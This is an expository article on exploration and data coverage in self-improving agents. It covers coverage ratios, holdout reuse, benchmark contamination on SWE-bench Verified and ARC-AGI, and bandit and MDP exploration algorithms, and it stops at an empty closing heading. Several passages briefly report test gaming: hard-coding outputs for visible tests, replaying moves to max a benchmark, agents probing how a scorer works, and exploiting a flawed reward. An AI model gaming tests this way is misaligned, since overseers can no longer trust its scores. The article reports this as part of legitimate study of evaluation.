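# Exploration when the test tasks are unknown: how self-improving agents seek coverage of data they have not seen

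## Agents that produce their own training data

A self-improving agent is a program whose outputs influence the data it later learns from, and whose performance rises as a result. A familiar example is a chess program that learns from games against itself. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) gives a more recent example, a coding agent that edits a program until the visible tests pass. Much of the theory of such agents comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and receives numerical rewards.

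When an agent produces its own training data, its behaviour determines what data it sees, unlike a program trained on a ready-made dataset. People often test such an agent on tasks it has never seen and cannot inspect, so it has to gather experience broad enough to prepare it for them. Researchers call this exploration and have long studied how an agent might do it.

### States, actions and rewards

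The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook (2018) illustrates it with an office robot that collects empty drink cans and runs on a rechargeable battery. At each time step the robot is in a *state*, here its battery charge, which is either high or low. It then chooses an *action*, which can be to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, return to its base to recharge. One step later it receives a *reward*, a single number: one point for each can, and minus three if the battery dies during a search and someone has to rescue the robot.

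The randomness comes from the battery. A search that starts with a high charge sometimes leaves it high and sometimes runs it down to low, and a search that starts with a low charge may empty the battery. Waiting leaves the charge unchanged, and recharging always restores it. The MDP consists of the states, the actions, these probabilities and the rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

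A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that gives the probability of each action in every state, so a policy may include deliberate randomness. An *episode* is one run with a beginning and an end, such as one working day for the robot, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards in it. Where a task has no natural end, theorists usually shrink rewards by a constant factor for each step of delay, which keeps the total finite.

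Suppose that waiting brings in one can per step and searching brings in two, and that one in four searches on a high charge runs the battery down to low. A robot that always waits earns one point per step. A robot that searches on a high charge and recharges on a low one earns about 1.6 points per step, because over a long day it spends about four steps in five searching and the rest recharging. The two policies also produce different data. If the waiting robot starts with a full battery, its data contain only one combination of state and action, waiting on a high charge. The searching robot's data are roughly 80 per cent searching on a high charge and 20 per cent recharging on a low one. Theorists call these frequencies the policy's *occupancy*.

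### A closed system and three conditions

In a textbook MDP, the reward defines the goal, but *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) separates the two. Schaul imagines a closed system, which takes in nothing from outside and sends nothing out. The system contains an agent that changes over time, and an observer outside the system assesses the agent's performance. Schaul calls this an improvement process if performance keeps increasing, and *self-improvement* only if the agent's outputs also influence its own future learning.

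Since nothing enters the system, the agent cannot receive the observer's verdict. All feedback must come from internal proxies for that verdict, such as a reward function, recorded preferences, or a critic that scores the agent's outputs. The observer can watch what the agent happens to do, or can copy the agent and give the copy chosen tasks, in which case the original learns nothing from the test. For the coding agent, the visible tests are the proxy, and the observer might be a user who will run the finished program on inputs that no test contains.

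Real development seldom happens in a fully closed system. Developers read test scores and change the training accordingly, so the observer's judgement influences the training. Schaul acknowledges choosing the clearest case over the most practical one. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes present systems as bounded, verifiable loops that operate within objectives designed by people. The closed system is a limiting case, useful for isolating what the agent must do without outside help.

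Schaul's conditions for self-improvement are feedback, coverage and scale. Feedback must carry enough information to learn from and stay aligned with the observer's assessment. An agent can use feedback to correct its behaviour, but nothing inside a closed system corrects the feedback itself, so a badly designed reward function stays bad and the agent may learn to exploit it. Coverage means the agent's data keeps including whatever the observer cares about, even though the agent's own behaviour determines that data and can narrow it over time. Scale means enough computation, memory and experience. Schaul regards scale as a practical constraint that growing computing power may lift, whereas feedback and coverage determine whether improvement is possible in principle.

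The paper argues for its position without a formal proof. Its abstract presents the conditions as jointly sufficient for mastering any desired capability, while the section that defends them calls them necessary. The argument seems stronger for necessity. To support sufficiency, Schaul cites the history of reinforcement learning, in which fairly simple algorithms solved hard problems once they had enough experience and computation. Practical experience gives some support for singling out feedback and coverage. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical overview, sorts the failures of self-improving language models into seven groups. One concerns the difficulty of acquiring good data, including the loss of diversity when a model trains on its own output, and another concerns flaws in self-generated feedback.

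Coverage needs to be a separate condition because even perfect feedback does not ensure it. Schaul points out that an agent may fail to find a better behaviour even if feedback never ranks a worse one above it. The can-collecting robot can fail this way. Suppose it starts with a full battery and records the average reward from each action, counting untried actions as zero. It always chooses the action with the highest average and breaks ties with a coin toss. If the first toss favours waiting, the robot receives one can, so waiting now averages one and searching is still at zero. The robot therefore keeps waiting forever. Every reward it received was accurate, and the reward function would have scored searching accurately too, at two cans, but the robot never searched.

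Schaul's own example comes from mathematics. The observer checks only whether the agent has found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The agent writes statements and proofs, and a proof-checking program such as Lean verifies them. The agent earns a point for each new verified proof of a statement from a given collection, and it may store lemmas (intermediate results) for later use. Schaul describes the stock of verified results growing until it includes a proof of the hypothesis. He concedes that choosing mathematics avoids most of the problem of feedback. The problem of coverage remains, because even with a proof checker that makes no mistakes, the agent could keep collecting points for easier theorems without ever writing down the lemma that the hard proof needs.

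### The coverage ratio

Statisticians use the *coverage ratio* C to measure how far training data falls short of a target. Let the *training distribution* p(x) be how often each situation or task x occurs in the data the agent learns from, and let the *target distribution* q(x) be how often x occurs where the observer judges the agent. The *support* of a distribution is the set of situations to which it gives more than zero probability. C is the largest value of q(x)/p(x) over the support of the target, which is the largest factor by which any situation is more frequent in the target than in the training data. C equals 1 when the two distributions are identical and exceeds 1 otherwise.

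Now let e(x) be the agent's average error on situations of kind x, for instance its probability of giving a wrong answer, and assume that this error is the same in training and in the target. Then, summing over all x:

target error = Σ q(x) e(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · e(x) ≤ C · Σ p(x) e(x) = C × training error

The second equality multiplies and divides by p(x). The inequality then replaces every ratio with the largest one. This step requires e(x) to be non-negative, because multiplying a negative term by a larger factor would lower the sum. The bound requires no other property of the error, so it holds whether e(x) measures wrong answers, squared error or lost reward.

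Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, apply this inequality to learners that meet situations at different frequencies in training and testing, while the correct answers stay the same. One of their examples is forecasting the health of the general population from data on people affiliated with universities, who are probably younger and have better access to care. They conclude that a problem that is efficiently learnable without such a shift remains so with one if C is finite, and that the number of training examples needed grows only polynomially with C. Their learner may also see unlabelled examples from the target. An agent does not have even these examples when its observer withholds the test tasks, usually to measure how well it generalises.

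The effect can be large. Suppose an agent trains on three kinds of mathematics problem in the proportions 90, 9 and 1 per cent, while the observer's test contains equal numbers of each.

| Kind of problem | Share of training data | Share of target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 90% | 33.3% | 0.37 |
| Geometry | 9% | 33.3% | 3.7 |
| Combinatorics | 1% | 33.3% | 33.3 |

The coverage ratio is the largest entry in the last column, about 33. An agent that solves all the algebra and geometry problems but fails every combinatorics problem has a training error of 1 per cent and a target error of 33 per cent. The bound is exact here because all the error falls where the ratio is largest. Guaranteeing a target error below 5 per cent from the training error alone would require a training error below 0.15 per cent.

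These figures are long-run frequencies, and a finite sample can be worse. A batch of 100 training problems has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of containing no combinatorics.

If combinatorics never occurs in training, the last ratio has zero in its denominator, so C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. An agent with no training error may have a target error of zero or of 33 per cent, and further training on algebra and geometry problems will not show which. The agent may well succeed, since skill at algebra can carry over to counting problems. An infinite C therefore does not predict failure, because the ratio treats each kind of problem as unrelated to the rest. The value of C also depends on how one sorts tasks into kinds. Almost every long question put to a language model is new word for word, so without grouping similar questions the ratio would nearly always be infinite.

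An agent that does not know its target must prepare for the least favourable one. With the 90/9/1 training data, a test of only combinatorics would raise C to 100. If the training data contained equal shares of the three kinds, C would be at most 3 for any test drawn from them.

Reinforcement learning has a version of this ratio called concentrability. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) divide a policy's occupancy of each state-action pair by that pair's frequency in the data, and take the smallest constant that bounds the quotient everywhere. If the data come from the robot that only ever waits, this constant is infinite for the searching policy, which spends 80 per cent of its steps on something the data never contain. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), if the constant is finite for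 the best policy, a learner can get close to that policy from fixed data, using a number of samples proportional to the constant. If the constant is infinite, no algorithm can be guaranteed to do better than the policy that produced the data.

Rashidinejad and colleagues also define a stricter constant, the maximum over all policies, which is often much larger than the constant for the best policy alone. The stricter constant is more relevant to an agent whose task is unknown, since any policy might be the one it needs. Even when the task is known, the agent cannot compute its shortfall directly, because the definition refers to the best policy, which the agent has not yet found, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

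What an agent can do about a gap in its data depends on how it obtains that data. Chen and colleagues distinguish agents that can query a simulator about any state and action, agents limited to a fixed dataset, and agents that gather data by acting. The first kind can query the simulator about the missing situations, while the second cannot add any data. The third has to reach the missing situations through its own behaviour, which usually means giving up some reward.

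*Exploration* is the search for this missing data. An agent explores when it acts, or chooses data, to learn something new rather than to score well now. Its counterpart is exploitation, which means using present knowledge to earn reward. In Schaul's terms, an agent without access to the target must seek coverage for its own sake. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) describes exploration within a simulator as a way to widen the range of situations the training data covers. The simplest method it mentions is an occasional random action, which is enough for the waiting robot. If the robot picks at random between searching and waiting one step in ten, it will search within about twenty steps on average, collect two cans, and find that searching has done better than waiting so far. One in four of its searches on a high charge will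 also leave it with a low battery, a state its data had not contained. However, the robot has only two states and three actions, and Jiang and colleagues warn that random choices often become an inefficient way to find new data as the number of possible situations grows.

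## Why the test tasks may be withheld from an agent

The simplest way to close a gap in coverage would be to show the agent the tasks on which the observer will judge it, so that it could gather data in the same proportions. Sometimes the observer has the tasks but withholds them to get an honest measurement or to prevent cheating. The observer can still tell the agent which topics the tasks cover. In other cases the agent has no way to receive the observer's judgement, or nobody has the tasks, as when they are questions that users will ask in five years' time.

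### Measuring generalisation

An agent's score on tasks it has practised does not show how well it would do on others. An agent that has memorised the answers to 100 questions and one that has learned the method behind them both get full marks on those questions. Machine learning researchers therefore split their data at random into a training set and a *holdout*, or test set, and train the program only on the training set. Since the finished program does not depend on the holdout, its score there is a fair estimate of its accuracy on new cases from the same source.

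That reasoning covers a single use of the holdout. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who uses it more than once. Each example in their artificial data had 10,000 attributes and a random label, so no classifier (a program that predicts the label) could truly be right more than half the time. The analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. She kept an attribute only if it correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and more strongly than typical noise. About 500 attributes would pass this check by chance. A classifier that combined 500 attributes that passed scored over 63 per cent on the holdout and about 50 per cent on fresh data. The analyst had used the holdout only to confirm her choice of attributes, but this was enough to fit the classifier to chance patterns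 in the holdout.

Test tasks can also end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem description and the code before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. However, the problems and their solutions are on the public internet. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out remembered details. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some of the problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's identifier. The audit does not estimate how many points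 memory added to any model's score, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, keeps many of its tasks unpublished. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes two hidden sets of 120 tasks for the second version. The foundation has sent the "semi-private" tasks to commercial models over the internet, so they may have leaked. It uses the fully private tasks for final competition scores, and according to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) it runs the entries on machines without a network connection.

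Scores tend to fall on hidden tasks. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC research, reports drops of 10 to 20 per cent between public and private sets, although only 13 of the 66 papers it covers report scores on both. Poor generalisation may not account for the whole drop. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that one solver scored 76.1 per cent on public tasks and 72.9 per cent on semi-private ones, but tool use was disabled and servers failed frequently during the semi-private run.

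Hiding the tasks may not be enough if they closely resemble the public ones. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could prepare for hidden tasks. A model repeatedly generates new puzzles in the same format, solves them, checks the solutions with a reliable verifier and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, almost any hidden task will resemble one the model has trained on. As evidence that something like this has happened, the paper quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This shows that the model had been exposed to ARC data, but not that anyone used this training method. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it helped.

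An agent that ran this loop would be doing what Schaul's coverage condition requires, seeking broad data for a target it cannot see. ARC Prize counts the result as overfitting because the foundation wants to measure how well a system copes with an unfamiliar kind of task. The same result would satisfy someone who only wanted ARC puzzles solved. The third version of its benchmark is a collection of small games without instructions. The foundation published 25 games and withheld 110, which it deliberately built around mostly different mechanics.

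### Judgement that cannot reach the agent

By definition, a closed system gets no verdict from the observer, so this reason explains why a real system lacks the target only to the extent that the system is closed. Human ratings illustrate the trade-off between keeping a system closed and giving it aligned feedback. Schaul calls these ratings aligned by definition, but collecting them during training opens the system. A developer can close it again by training a reward model on stored ratings, but the reward model is unreliable on outputs unlike those that people rated.

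Closure stops outside verdicts from reaching the agent during learning, but a designer could still put the test tasks into the system beforehand. In Schaul's mathematical example, the designer could add the Riemann hypothesis to the statements that earn points. So if an agent in a closed system has no access to the test tasks, either the designer did not have them or had a reason other than closure to leave them out.

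### Tasks that do not exist yet

The designer often does not have the test tasks. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a virtual assistant that answers questions, buys products and hails taxis. They argue that any fixed dataset for training it is incomplete, because there are infinitely many facts about the world, and becomes outdated, because events, products and even the use of language change. In the coverage ratio, the target q changes while the training distribution p stays fixed. A product launched after training has a p of zero, so the ratio is infinite once a user asks about it.

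The full set of test tasks can be hard to specify. Jiang and colleagues define one model as more general than another only relative to a set of tasks, and unless the context suggests otherwise, they take that set to be everything people do, would do or would benefit from. Nobody can list that set or draw a random sample from it. A developer may have records of past requests, which are a sample of last year's tasks and probably a good guide to common requests, but they contain nothing about a service that opens next month. The developer therefore couldn't give the agent the full set of tasks, and this seems the strongest reason for an agent to explore broadly.

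### Tests that an agent can exploit

An agent that knows exactly how the observer will score it may find ways to score well without doing the task. The coding agent that edits a program until the visible tests pass could write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. The ARC Prize Foundation showed the same problem in its own games when it released a program that scores 100 per cent on all 25 public games by replaying human moves.

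Less direct preparation for a test can also make its scores misleading. The foundation hired researchers to build "harnesses", programs that wrap a language model in extra instructions and tools, and gave them only three of the public games to work from. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent alone and 97.1 per cent with a harness. In another game it scored 0 per cent either way. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the benefit does not carry over to unseen games. But neither game is among the three that the paper says the researchers started with, so it would be safer to conclude that the benefit does not carry over reliably.

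Withholding the test tasks may simply redirect an agent's effort towards the scoring system. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in one evaluation seemed motivated mainly to learn how its scorer worked.

Hidden criteria can also be unfair. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, chosen because an earlier model did not solve them consistently, and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of those 138. In one, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI at first recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*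 after estimating that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken. An observer can avoid this problem by hiding the tests but stating every requirement they check.

### Degrees of ignorance

The table orders these cases by how much the agent knows about the test tasks, from everything to nothing. For each case, it gives the coverage ratio that an agent can guarantee if it can choose its own data.

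| What the agent knows | What it can do | Guaranteed coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The target | Match it, or reweight existing data | 1 if it matches |
| That the target is one of K candidates | Mix the candidates | K |
| A sample of target tasks | Estimate the proportions | None for kinds missing from the sample |
| Only the N kinds of task that may occur | Spread its data evenly | N |
| Nothing | No strategy has a justification | None |

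An agent that knows the target but already has its data can reweight the data by counting each example q(x)/p(x) times. Suppose it reweights the earlier 90/9/1 mixture of algebra, geometry and combinatorics to match a target of equal thirds. The proportions are then correct, but the few combinatorics problems carry a third of the total weight. Statisticians often calculate the effective sample size by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here, 1,000 reweighted problems are about as informative as 80 drawn from the target. If the data contain no combinatorics, reweighting cannot make up for its absence.

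With K candidate targets, the agent can train on an equal mixture of them, p(x) = (1/K) Σ qₖ(x). Whichever candidate is the real one, its ratio qₖ(x)/p(x) is at most K, because the sum includes qₖ(x) and has no negative terms. The harm from not knowing the target is therefore limited by the number of candidates, however many situations each contains.

An agent with a *prior*, a probability for each candidate, can aim for the average case instead. Suppose the test will be entirely algebra with probability 80 per cent, and entirely geometry or entirely combinatorics with probability 10 per cent each. Training in those proportions matches the average target exactly, but gives a ratio of 10 if the test turns out to be combinatorics. Training in equal thirds keeps the ratio at 3 whichever test comes up, but raises it from 1 to 2.4 against the average target. Some later methods also prepare for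 the worst case, but measure it by regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's return.

An agent can learn about common tasks from a sample, but little about rare ones. If a kind of task makes up 1 per cent of the target, a random sample of 300 tasks still has about a 5 per cent chance of missing it. To guard against this, the agent can spend half its effort in the sample's proportions and half evenly across all N kinds of task. The ratio of a kind's share of the target to its share of the agent's effort is then at most 2N, and at most twice what it would be if the agent followed the sample's proportions alone.

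*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) aims to show people how a trained agent will behave once its surroundings change. In its example, an agent always starts training in the top-left room of a small grid world and walks to a goal, so recordings of its training never show it in the top-right room, where it may start at test time. The researchers know which states are reachable but not which ones the test will start from, so they assume that all are equally likely. A second policy steers the agent to one of these states, and the original policy then takes over while people watch. Viewers who saw these recordings did better than others on one of the study's two tasks. The steering policy was hand-written for a simple world, and an agent in a larger one would have to learn how to reach all the states, which is much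 harder. An agent that knows its surroundings but not its reward also has to cover every possibility, and theorists later calculated how many samples this takes.

Frost and colleagues' assumption covers a new starting point if the agent could have reached it in training. They expect it to cover small local changes too, such as a different response to an action in a few places. It is unlikely to help if the agent starts somewhere it could never have reached in training, or if every action has a new effect.

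### The no-free-lunch objection

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996) seems to rule out any general advice about what data to gather. Every learning method does equally well on cases it has not seen, averaged over all possible targets. Suppose a test has ten yes-or-no questions and an agent may learn the answers to any five. If all 1,024 possible patterns of answers are equally likely, the answers it learns don't help it guess the rest, so it can expect to get 7.5 questions right whichever five it learns. Its choice of questions lowers its expected score only if it repeats some. If it used all five chances on the same question, it could expect to get only 5.5 right.

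The usual reply is that the average gives equal weight to worlds in which the data an agent has seen tell it nothing about the data it hasn't. Nearly all of the 1,024 patterns look like random noise, whereas real tasks are often related, as when skill at algebra helps with counting problems. Treating all targets as equally likely is itself an implausible assumption. This reply seems right, but it means that every coverage strategy relies on some assumption about the target, which anyone proposing the strategy should state.

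Dividing practice equally among topics also involves such an assumption, because the result depends on how the designer lists the topics. An agent that divides its practice equally among algebra, geometry and combinatorics gives geometry a third of its time. If the designer had listed 30 topics instead, 20 of them in geometry, an equal division would give geometry two thirds. ARC Prize is unusually open about its assumptions. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the games draw only on "core knowledge", such as the persistence of objects, basic geometry, simple physics and the idea that some things pursue goals, and they exclude language and cultural symbols. A developer therefore knows what knowledge the hidden games may require without having seen any of them.

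### A validation set as a stand-in

An observer can withhold the test but release a *validation set*, a sample of tasks like those in the test. Schaul suggests using this set to steer exploration. The agent or its designer checks which validation tasks the agent does badly on, then gathers more data of that kind. ARC Prize competitions similarly use semi-private tasks for intermediate scores and private tasks for final scores.

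Every check against a validation set leaks some information about it, and Dwork and colleagues show how to bound the risk this creates. Suppose an analysis fixed in advance would mislead with probability β. If the choice of analysis depends on k earlier yes-or-no answers from the same data, there are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers, so the probability of being misled is at most 2ᵏβ. For a validation set of 1,000 tasks, the chance that a pass rate is off by more than five percentage points is at most 1.3 per cent before any reuse. After seven answers, the bound exceeds 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. With 10,000 tasks, it stays below 100 per cent for about 70 answers. This is a worst case, and ordinary use may do far less harm, but a self-improving agent could easily ask for thousands of scores.

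Their method, Thresholdout, makes the answers less revealing. It sits between the analyst and the holdout, and handles each question, such as how often a given model is right, as follows:

1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a small threshold, blurred with random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the result holds up.
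3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that reveal almost nothing about any single record. To answer m questions within an error τ, with a probability β of failing, Thresholdout needs a holdout whose size grows roughly as √B × ln(m/β)/τ², where B is the budget of questions that reveal overfitting. If the m questions were fixed in advance, the required size would be about the same but without the factor of √B. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting to the holdout. In a second experiment,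 where 20 attributes carried real information, she still found a good classifier.

*The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, describes the limit on failed questions as a weakness. This limit could matter a good deal to an agent that keeps generating its own data. If the data drift away from the target, training and validation scores will disagree, and each disagreement uses up budget. Thresholdout's guarantee also covers only the distribution the holdout came from. If the virtual assistant's validation set consists of last year's requests, Thresholdout can keep its scores accurate for those requests, but it cannot correct for what users have started asking since.

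## Exploration for one known reward, up to 2015

Until about 2015, theorists of exploration mostly studied agents that learn in one fixed environment and receive the same reward they will be judged on. Such an agent has to explore because it does not know at first which actions earn that reward, but it needs data only about the parts of the environment that could affect its score.

### Random deviations from the best-looking action

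The simplest setting is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine. The agent has several machines and plays one at a time. Each machine pays out at random around its own fixed average. The agent's choices do not change the machines, so it can try any of them at any time.

Under the *epsilon-greedy* rule, the agent picks a machine at random with a small probability ε and otherwise plays the machine with the best average so far. The can-collecting robot that chose at random one step in ten followed this rule with ε = 0.1. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, point out that a constant ε makes regret grow in proportion to the number of plays, because the random choices never stop. If two machines give one point with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, an agent with ε = 0.1 plays the worse machine about 5 per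 cent of the time and loses an average of 0.3 points each time, or about 1,500 points over 100,000 plays.

If ε instead shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of plays so far, regret grows only with the logarithm of n. But to set the rate, the agent must know in advance a lower bound on the gap between the best machine and the second best. In simulations by Auer and colleagues, a well-tuned version of this rule did best on most of the seven bandits tested. No single setting worked well on all of them, though, and performance fell quickly when the setting was wrong.

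*Boltzmann exploration* makes the randomness depend on the averages. The agent chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ), where Q(a) is its estimate of the action's value and τ, the "temperature", sets the amount of randomness. If the robot's averages are two cans for searching and one for waiting, it searches 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98 per cent of the time at 0.25. An action with a very low average therefore gets fewer tries than one whose average is close to the best. Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer prove regret bounds for variants of both rules in *Finite-Time Regret Bounds for the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. In their basic form, though, neither rule takes account of how many tries an average is based on, so an action that failed once by bad luck is treated the same as one that has failed a thousand times.

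### Optimism and the UCB formula

An optimistic agent gives the benefit of the doubt to whatever it has tried least. The algorithm UCB1 of Auer and colleagues (the letters stand for "upper confidence bound") plays each machine once and from then on always plays the machine i with the highest value of

(average reward from i) + √(2 ln t / nᵢ)

Here t is the total number of plays so far, nᵢ is the number of plays of machine i, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The second term is the width of a confidence interval, so the sum is a plausible upper limit for the machine's true average. Suppose that after 100 plays machine A has averaged 0.6 over 90 plays and machine B has averaged 0.4 over 10. The formula gives 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92 for A and 0.4 + 0.96 = 1.36 for B, so the agent plays B. The agent gains reward if B turns out to be good, and otherwise soon returns to A because B's second term shrinks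 with each play.

Auer and colleagues prove that a machine whose average is Δ below the best gets at most 8 ln n / Δ² of the n plays on average, plus a small constant. For the machines that pay with probability 0.9 and 0.6, this limits the worse machine to about 1,030 of 100,000 plays and the regret to about 310 points, compared with 1,500 for the constant ε. Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that regret must grow at least logarithmically, so later methods could improve only the constant factor.

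The same bound implies that at most about 1 per cent of the data concerns the worse machine after 100,000 plays, and at most about 0.12 per cent after a million. For an observer who cares only about that machine, the coverage ratio is therefore at least 97 after 100,000 plays and 810 after a million. This does little harm in a bandit, because a thousand plays are plenty for estimating an average and the agent never abandons the machine. Gaps in coverage are more serious when an agent has to travel to collect its data.

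### A chain of 20 correct actions

In one example, an agent moves along a chain of 20 states with two actions in each. The correct action leads to the next state and the other leads back to the start. Which action is correct varies along the chain without any pattern. An episode lasts 20 steps. The only reward is one point for the correct action in the last state, so the agent needs 20 correct actions in a row.

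An agent that acts at random succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in 1,048,576 episodes. Epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration do no better until their first success, because every average is zero until then and both rules choose at random between equal averages. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* proves that the number of explorations epsilon-greedy needs on a similar "key-lock" chain grows exponentially with the number of states. A small reward for the wrong action makes the problem worse. If the wrong action gave a hundredth of a point, it would become the greedy choice in the early states, and with ε = 0.1 the agent would choose correctly there only 5 per cent of the time.

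### E3 and R-max

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, describe an algorithm that avoids this exponential search in any MDP with a manageable number of states. They call it E3, for "Explicit Explore or Exploit". It works as follows:

1. In a state it does not yet know well, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there, and records the reward and the next state.
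2. Once it has visited a state often enough for its estimates to be reliable, it marks the state as *known*.
3. In a known state, it plans ahead using a model of the known states only, with one extra state standing for everything else. It works out one plan that earns the most reward among the known states and another that is most likely to leave them.
4. If the first plan comes close to the best possible return, the agent follows it. Otherwise it follows the second plan, and goes back to step 1 when it reaches an unknown state.

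The proof has two cases. If the best policy for the whole environment mostly stays among the known states, the agent can find an equally good plan in its model. If that policy has a fair chance of leaving the known states, the agent can find a plan that leaves them too. Each departure adds data about an unknown state, so the agent knows every state after a limited number of departures. Epsilon-greedy changes one action at a time, whereas an E3 agent follows a plan of several steps to reach unknown states.

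*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) replaces the two plans with one. An R-max agent keeps a model of the whole environment and always follows the best plan in that model. Until it has tried a state-action pair m times, it assumes the pair pays the largest possible reward, Rmax, and leads to an imaginary state that pays Rmax forever. After m tries, it replaces the assumption with what it has observed and plans again. The agent explores by pursuing these imaginary rewards, so the algorithm has no separate exploration step.

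Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that whenever the agent follows such a plan, it either earns a near-optimal reward or has a reasonable chance of trying an unknown pair. They wanted their algorithm to work in two-player games too, where an opponent may be able to stop the agent from exploring. If the opponent does, the agent stays among known pairs, where its model is accurate, so it earns the good reward the model predicted.

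On the chain, m = 1 is enough because nothing is random. The agent initially treats all 40 state-action pairs (20 states with two actions each) as maximally rewarding. If its first action is wrong, it learns that this action gives no reward and leads back to the start. It then tries the other action and reaches the second state, where it has tried neither action. A wrong action there returns it to the start, so it repeats the one step it knows and takes the other action. After each wrong guess, it only has to retrace known steps, whereas an agent choosing at random has to rediscover the whole route.

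In every episode, the agent either tries at least one pair it still counts as unknown or already follows the rewarding route. If it needs m tries for each pair, it therefore spends at most 40m episodes exploring. For a chain of n steps, the limit is 2nm episodes.

| Steps in the chain | Random actions: average episodes to first success | R-max with m = 1: most episodes spent exploring | R-max with m = 10: most episodes spent exploring |
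|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 200 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 400 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 80 | 800 |

If actions sometimes fail at random, the agent needs more tries to estimate where each one leads. The proof sets m at about (4NTRmax/ε)³, where N is the number of states, T is the number of steps a good policy needs to approach its long-run average reward, and ε is now the acceptable loss of reward per step. The formula is polynomial, but its values can be enormous. For the 20-step chain, even with T = 20, an ε of 0.01 requires about 4 × 10¹⁵ tries per pair, far more than random search would need. The formula has to work for the hardest environment of that size, and a user would normally choose a much smaller m. Kearns and Singh say their own bounds are far too large to establish practical relevance.

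### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling goes back to *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another* (Thompson, 1933). Thompson wanted to use even very scarce data to guide decisions that could not wait for more. The agent keeps a probability for each possible model of its environment. It draws one model at random according to those probabilities, acts as if that model were true, and uses the result to update the probabilities.

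Suppose treatment A has cured six patients out of ten, treatment B is untried, and every cure rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The next patient gets B if the cure rate drawn for B is higher than the one drawn for A, which has about a 42 per cent chance of happening. If B then failed ten times in a row, its chance of being chosen again would fall to about 0.2 per cent. Unlike Boltzmann exploration, this rule depends on the amount of evidence as well as on the averages.

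In an MDP, the agent draws a complete model, works out the best policy for it and follows that policy for an episode. Suppose it knows the layout of the 20-step chain but thinks either action is equally likely to be correct in each state. Every model it draws includes a guess at the correct action in each state. The agent follows these guesses until one proves wrong, and then it knows the correct action in that state, so it fails in at most 20 episodes. This limit depends heavily on the initial beliefs. An agent that started out certain the chain held no reward would have no reason to walk to the end.

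### What the guarantees cover

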